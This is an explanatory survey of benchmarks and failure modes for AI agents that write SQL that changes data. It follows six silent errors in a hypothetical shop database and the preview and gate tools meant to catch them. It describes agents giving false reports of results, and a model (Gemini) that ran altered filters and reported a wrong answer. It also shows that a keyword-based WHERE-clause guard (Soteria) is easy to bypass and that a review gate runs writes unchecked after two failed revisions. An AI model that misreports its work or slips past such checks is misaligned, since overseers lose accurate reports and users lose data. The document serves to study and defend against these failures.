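*SWE-SQL* (Li, Li et al., 2025) introduced BIRD-CRITIC, the first large benchmark to score faulty writes separately. Its tasks come from Stack Overflow questions about SQL that didn't work. In each task, the model receives the user's description, the faulty SQL and the database structure, and must correct the SQL. One part has 530 PostgreSQL tasks, and another has 570 tasks across PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQL Server and Oracle.

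A SELECT is easy to score by comparing its result with the right one. Different statements can make the same change correctly, so Li and colleagues wrote a test script for every task and counted a task as solved only if the model's SQL passed every test. They also ran deliberately broken SQL through the scripts to make sure the tests would fail on it.

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu et al., 2025) uses a similar scoring method but makes the requests vague on purpose. A simulated user answers the model's questions, then makes a second request that may depend on what the first one changed. The model works in a fresh PostgreSQL 14 database each time. In the agentic version, the model decides when to explore the database, ask the user or submit SQL, within a fixed budget. The tasks come from *LiveSQLBench* (BIRD Team, 2025), in which the requests are unambiguous.

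| Benchmark | Data management tasks | Best score on them | Same model on read queries | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD-CRITIC, PostgreSQL part | 88 of 530 | 57.95% (o3-mini) | 32.30% | June 2025 |
| BIRD-INTERACT, full set, agentic | 190 of 600 | 58.42% on first requests (GPT-5) | 15.61% | October 2025 |
| LiveSQLBench | 90 of the first 270 | No separate score; 41.60% on all 870 tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | No separate score | March 2026 |

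Models did much better on data management than on reads. Huo and colleagues say this is because data management statements follow standard, predictable patterns, while analytical questions depend on business logic that differs between companies. GPT-5's score fell to 30.00% on the follow-up requests.

These scores don't measure how often agents damage data. A failed task may mean that PostgreSQL rejected the SQL, which harms nothing, or that the model didn't ask about one of the roughly four ambiguities in each BIRD-INTERACT request. The models' reliance on trial and error is more worrying. In the agentic version, 60.87% of their actions were submitting SQL or asking the user, although these used the most budget per action, and the models spent much less effort on reading the schema. Trial and error is harmless in a disposable database, but on the shop's live server each trial could be a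 committed write.

The published results are also old. The public leaderboard for BIRD Team's *BIRD-CRITIC* (2025) has no entry later than April 2025, and its best score on the multi-database set is 35.5%. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey from November, still lists o3-mini's results as the best on that benchmark. LayerLens, a company that sells model evaluations, reported 34.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Claude Opus 4.6 on BIRD-CRITIC* (2026). o3-mini did at least as well a year earlier, so the two tests probably had different setups. None of these leaderboards covers models released since March 2026.

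The benchmark in *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025) may have the mix of tasks closest to an agent's routine work. It has 1,072 tasks in 13 domains. About half of its operations are UPDATEs, 11% are INSERTs and 11% are DELETEs.

### What the error classifications cover

Several papers classify the SQL errors that language models make. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) classifies the errors GPT models made on Spider and BIRD. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) sorts 999 incorrect translations of BIRD questions into nine main categories. *ErrorLLM* (2026) lists twelve types, including wrong values, incorrect or redundant conditions, and misused date functions. *Query and Conquer* (2025) gives a shorter list that includes incomplete conditions and faulty joins.

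*PV-SQL* (2026) also measures how common some types of error are, using GPT-4o to classify why six models had failed BIRD tasks. Synthesis errors caused 33.9% of the failures. These include leaving out a requirement in the question, as with the shop's missing payment condition. The figure is approximate, because a manual check of 100 tasks found that GPT-4o had labeled 88% correctly.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns reads. Much of it should apply to writes, because an UPDATE chooses its rows with the same kind of WHERE clause as a SELECT. But two kinds of mistake happen only with writes. A write can damage data if it runs twice, and it can cascade to other rows.

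*When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra were asked to write an INSERT or UPDATE for each of six data rules, five times per model. When the prompt left out the rules, every answer was a bare statement that would have silently broken the rule. The models had no way of knowing the rules, but agents are often in that position. When the prompt stated the rules, the models added more checks, and the SQL became long and inconsistent. For one rule, its average length rose from 16 words to 153. Some statements contained, without warning, unfilled placeholders that would have corrupted the data.

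Tests of whether models can repair SQL often give them an error message to work from, as *Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios* (2026) does. The six errors below don't produce one. The examples assume that 8,000 of the shop's 200,000 customers have never ordered anything, and that a few phone orders have no customer number.

### Conditions left out

The UPDATE that omits the payment condition is the easiest of the six to catch, because every preview that estimates, counts or lists the affected rows shows far too many. Only a linter misses it, because the statement has a WHERE clause.

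Some safeguards built for agents have the same weakness. *Soteria* (2026), which enforces rules on agents' tool calls, requires every DELETE and UPDATE to include a WHERE clause, but checks this only by searching the statement for the word. The shop's UPDATE would pass, and so would an UPDATE of the whole table with a WHERE only inside a subquery.

Smaller omissions are harder to see. Of the 50,000 orders, 500 have already been delivered to the customer who pays by invoice. If the manager had asked the agent to leave delivered orders alone and the agent forgot, it would cancel 50,000 orders instead of 49,500. The planner's estimate was 57,000, which is too far off to distinguish the two, and a reviewer who expects "around 50,000" would approve. A grouped data diff would reveal the mistake in its line for delivered orders.

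### Joins that match several rows

Suppose the shop wants each customer's record to show the date of their latest order. The agent adds a column and fills it from the orders table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN last_order_at timestamptz;

UPDATE customers c SET last_order_at = o.placed_at
FROM orders o
WHERE o.customer_id = c.customer_id;
-- UPDATE 192000
```

When an UPDATE joins customers to orders to copy an order date, a customer with ten orders matches ten rows. PostgreSQL updates the customer once, using whichever row it reaches first, and ignores the other nine without a warning. Which row comes first depends on the order in which PostgreSQL reads the tables, so many customers will get the date of an old order.

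The row count is right, because 192,000 customers have ordered something. The planner estimate is more helpful here than a trial run. In the EXPLAIN output, the step beneath the Update shows about 2,000,000 rows because it counts matches, not customers. An estimate ten times the size of the table being changed is a clear sign of repeated matches.

A data diff shows 192,000 empty values replaced by plausible dates. To find the error, the reviewer would have to look up a customer's orders or run a query that counts orders placed after their customer's `last_order_at`; the count should be 0. The dates may also change between the preview and the commit if PostgreSQL chooses a different query plan. A tool that compares only the primary keys of the changed rows won't detect this, because the same customers are updated both times.

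The correct statement asks for the latest date explicitly:

```sql
UPDATE customers c SET last_order_at = (
    SELECT max(o.placed_at) FROM orders o
    WHERE o.customer_id = c.customer_id
);
```

The agent could also write the original join as a MERGE, a statement that updates one table from another. PostgreSQL raises an error if a MERGE would change the same row twice.

### NOT IN and a missing customer number

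Next, the manager asks the agent to delete the customers who have never ordered anything.

```sql
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE customer_id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders);
-- DELETE 0
```

The subquery returns a list of customer numbers that includes NULL, from the telephone orders. SQL treats NULL as an unknown value. Customer 5 has no orders, but the condition is true for that customer only if 5 differs from everything on the list. Comparing 5 with NULL gives an unknown result, so the condition is neither true nor false, and DELETE removes only rows for which it is true. A single telephone order therefore prevents the statement from deleting any of the 8,000 customers.

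No data has been damaged, so the main risk is a false report. The agent may tell the manager that the shop has no inactive customers, and the shop then keeps the personal details of 8,000 people it meant to remove. Counting the rows first doesn't help, because a SELECT with the same condition also returns 0. The planner estimate is about 100,000 rows, half the table, because PostgreSQL doesn't look inside the subquery and uses a default guess.

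A test database can hide this error. If every order in the test data has a customer, the DELETE works there but deletes nothing in production. A branch of the real data reproduces the fault, but someone still has to notice that zero deleted rows is wrong. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes a data analysis system that inspects the values and join keys when a query with a filter or join returns no rows, then reports its findings to the agent. The agent decides whether to revise the query, since an empty result can be correct. The same check on a DELETE that matched nothing could reveal the NULL in the list.

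The usual remedy is NOT EXISTS, which asks whether a matching order exists and isn't affected by the NULL:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers c
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders o
                  WHERE o.customer_id = c.customer_id);
-- DELETE 8000
```

### Midnight in the wrong time zone

Suppose the agent previews the cancellation with a fixed date in place of `now()`. On 1 October the 30-day limit falls on 1 September, so the agent writes:

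```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE paid = false AND placed_at < '2026-09-01';
```

PostgreSQL reads this date as midnight in the session's time zone. The shop is in Berlin, where midnight UTC in September is 2 a.m. If the session uses UTC, the statement includes orders placed in the first two hours of 1 September, Berlin time. At 3,300 orders a day, that is about 275 orders, of which about eight are unpaid. The shop cancels 50,008 orders instead of 50,000.

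A reviewer won't notice a difference of eight rows, and the planner's estimate can't reveal it because it is already off by 7,000 rows. The time of the newest changed order is a clue if the diff displays Berlin time, which dates the order 01:58 on 1 September. In UTC, the same order appears at 23:58 on 31 August and looks correct.

The time zone setting can also differ between the preview and the commit. A developer's laptop may use Berlin time while the release server uses UTC, so identical SQL can select different rows. A tool would prevent this if it compared the changed rows' keys with those from the preview before committing, but not if it compared only the SQL text. The agent can avoid the problem by writing the time zone into the condition, as in `timestamptz '2026-09-01 00:00 Europe/Berlin'`.

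### A backfill that runs twice

A backfill is a statement that fills a new column for existing rows. Suppose the shop adds an `order_count` column to its customers table, starting at 0. The agent first plans to go through the orders in batches, so it writes the statement to add to a running total. Then it decides to do everything at once:

```sql
UPDATE customers c SET order_count = c.order_count + t.n
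FROM (SELECT customer_id, count(*) AS n
      FROM orders GROUP BY customer_id) t
WHERE t.customer_id = c.customer_id;
-- first run:  UPDATE 192000, counts add up to about 2,000,000
-- second run: UPDATE 192000, counts add up to about 4,000,000
```

The first run is correct, but the second doubles every number, even though it returns the same row count and PostgreSQL gives it the same estimate. An agent might rerun the statement because its connection dropped before the success message arrived, or after a late timeout error like the one from Prisma's budgets. A migration tool's record of what it has applied prevents some repeats, but it doesn't cover SQL that an agent sends directly.

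A test on a database branch may miss the error of running a write twice. If the write adds to existing totals and the branch was created before the first run on production, the test produces correct totals, but a second run on production doubles them. A data diff against current production data shows the problem if it includes old values, since a customer's total changing from 10 to 20 is suspicious when the column should have started at 0.

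The agent can test for this fault by running the backfill twice in one transaction, comparing the totals after each run, and rolling back. If the backfill sets `order_count = t.n` instead of adding `t.n` to the existing count, the second run leaves the totals unchanged, so an accidental repeat does no harm beyond the extra load.

### Duplicate customers and their orders

Before the shop can forbid two customers from sharing an email address, it has to remove 500 duplicate accounts. The agent keeps the older account in each pair:

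```sql
DELETE FROM customers c USING customers older
WHERE c.email = older.email
  AND c.customer_id > older.customer_id;
-- DELETE 500
```

The manager expected 500 deletions, and each deleted account is a duplicate. But the foreign key cascades, so PostgreSQL also deletes every order those customers placed from their newer accounts, about 5,000 if they ordered as often as everyone else.

The estimate leaves out the cascade. It also wrongly predicts about 67,000 deleted customers, because PostgreSQL assumes that `c.customer_id > older.customer_id` holds for a third of the matches. A diff of the customers table alone looks correct, since it shows 500 removed rows whose email addresses all still exist. The cascaded deletions appear only in a preview that covers every table. A rolled-back run can show them through PostgreSQL's per-table counts, and a branch test can compare the number of orders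 before and after.

The agent should move the orders to the older accounts before the deletion. If it uses an UPDATE with a join, a person who registered three times will match two older accounts, and PostgreSQL will pick one of them arbitrarily.

### The six errors compared

In this table, a branch test runs the statement on a branch of production and then runs the shop's own tests there. The data diff covers all tables and includes old values.

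| Error | Rolled-back run | Planner estimate | Linter | Branch test | Data diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment condition missing | Caught: 1,900,000 rows instead of 50,000 | Caught: about 1.9 million rows | Missed: the statement has a WHERE clause | Caught: the count is the same as in production | Caught: 1,850,000 paid orders change |
| Join matches several orders | Missed: 192,000 customers is the right number | Caught: 2,000,000 matches for 200,000 customers | Missed: the SQL doesn't show that customer numbers repeat | Perhaps: only if a test looks up the latest order | Perhaps: the dates look normal unless the reviewer checks the orders |
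| NOT IN with a NULL | Missed: 0 rows can mean that there was nothing to delete | Missed: 100,000 is a default guess | Perhaps: a rule could flag every NOT IN with a subquery | Perhaps: only if a test expects deletions | Missed: the diff is empty |
| Wrong time zone | Missed: 50,008 looks like 50,000 | Missed: its normal error is far larger | Missed: the text is the same in every time zone | Perhaps: only if a test covers orders just after midnight | Perhaps: the newest order gives it away if the diff shows Berlin time |
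| Backfill runs twice | Missed: both runs change 192,000 rows | Missed: both runs have the same estimate | Missed: the SQL doesn't show earlier runs | Perhaps: only if the test repeats the backfill or the branch is recent | Caught: the old values aren't 0 |
| Delete cascades to orders | Perhaps: the count is right, but per-table counts show 5,000 lost orders | Missed: the plan leaves out cascades | Missed: another file declares the cascade | Caught: if a test counts the orders before and after | Caught: 5,000 removed orders appear |

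A tool that showed only the number of changed rows would miss the last five errors, as well as the smaller omission that cancels 500 delivered orders. In three of the five, the agent selects the right customers but writes wrong values or damages another table. In the other two, it selects the wrong rows, but their number looks normal.

The diff does best overall, but it is the only preview in the table that relies on someone reading rows. A program can catch three of the errors by computing a single number for each while the transaction is open. The number of orders shouldn't change when the agent deletes duplicate customers, the order counts should add up to the number of orders with a customer, and no order should be later than its customer's `last_order_at`.

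### Whether a model can review its own preview

A model may not be able to predict the effect of a statement it has written. In *MongoBench*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this on MongoDB, a database that stores documents instead of rows. They gave four models a filter and a small collection, eight documents on average, and asked which documents the filter would match. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. Three of the models had written the 300 questions, and a real MongoDB server supplied the correct answers.

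| Model | Prediction alone | With a sheet of matching rules | Allowed to run the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 72.3% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 95.3% | 92.1% |

The models got 10% to 31% of their own questions wrong. Comparisons with null were hardest, and Gemini answered only 43% of those questions correctly. In MongoDB, a search for values greater than null matches nothing, much as the shop's NOT IN deletes nobody. Ordinary filters should be easier, because every question combined three or four known traps. Chen and colleagues tested filters for reading documents, not for updating them.

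When Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong, it usually predicted too few documents, which would make a deletion look smaller than it is. GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually erred by predicting too many. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model's forecast is cautious.

Running the filter nearly solved the problem for three models. Gemini, however, often ran a different filter from the one it was given. On 28% of questions, none of the filters it ran passed a check against the original, and in each run it got about 22 of those questions wrong. In one case, it put extra quotation marks around a field name, so the server searched for a field that didn't exist. Gemini made eight attempts and still answered that no documents matched, when two did. Chen and colleagues recommend that software run the original filter and return the result unaltered, without letting the model reconcile it with its prediction. Gemini's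 altered filters are another reason for a tool to preview the exact statement it will later commit.

A model reviewing the result of a write must also recognise when that result is wrong. BIRD-INTERACT offers some evidence on this. In its conversational version, a model whose SQL fails the test scripts gets feedback and one chance to revise. On the first data management requests, this added between 2.12 percentage points (GPT-5) and 11.11 (o3-mini), and even then no model solved more than 38.62%. The prompt in *Talk Less, Verify More* (2026) also reveals that there is an error, since it shows the execution result and instructs the model to correct the "buggy" SQL. An agent looking at `DELETE 500` isn't told whether its SQL is wrong.

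The models that Ang and colleagues tested had no such hint either, and they often misjudged whether a query broke a simple rule. An agent that forgot about payment is also poorly suited to review its own preview, because it will compare the result with the same mistaken idea of the task. A second model that sees only the manager's request and the grouped changes would at least not start from the first model's SQL. None of these studies tested whether a model would commit its own faulty write after seeing a preview of it.

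The system around the model also needs a rule for writes that keep failing review. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that checks each write before it runs. If the check finds a problem, the gate discards the write and sends the model an explanation, and the model tries again. After two revisions, the next attempt runs without a check so that the gate can't block the agent forever. That is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, but on the shop's live database the gate would run a write that the agent had repeatedly got wrong. There, the gate should stop and ask a person instead.

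*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, which makes this comparison without a model. Before the commit, it collects the lasting changes that an agent's action makes and compares them with what the application approved. On 206 business tasks, it let through every clean run and stopped every incorrect commit tested. The result is promising, but it covers only the faults the researchers chose to introduce. At the shop, this comparison should catch the 5,000 deleted orders, because the manager approved changes only to customers. It would catch the wrong time zone only if the approval listed the individual orders or gave the deadline in Berlin time.
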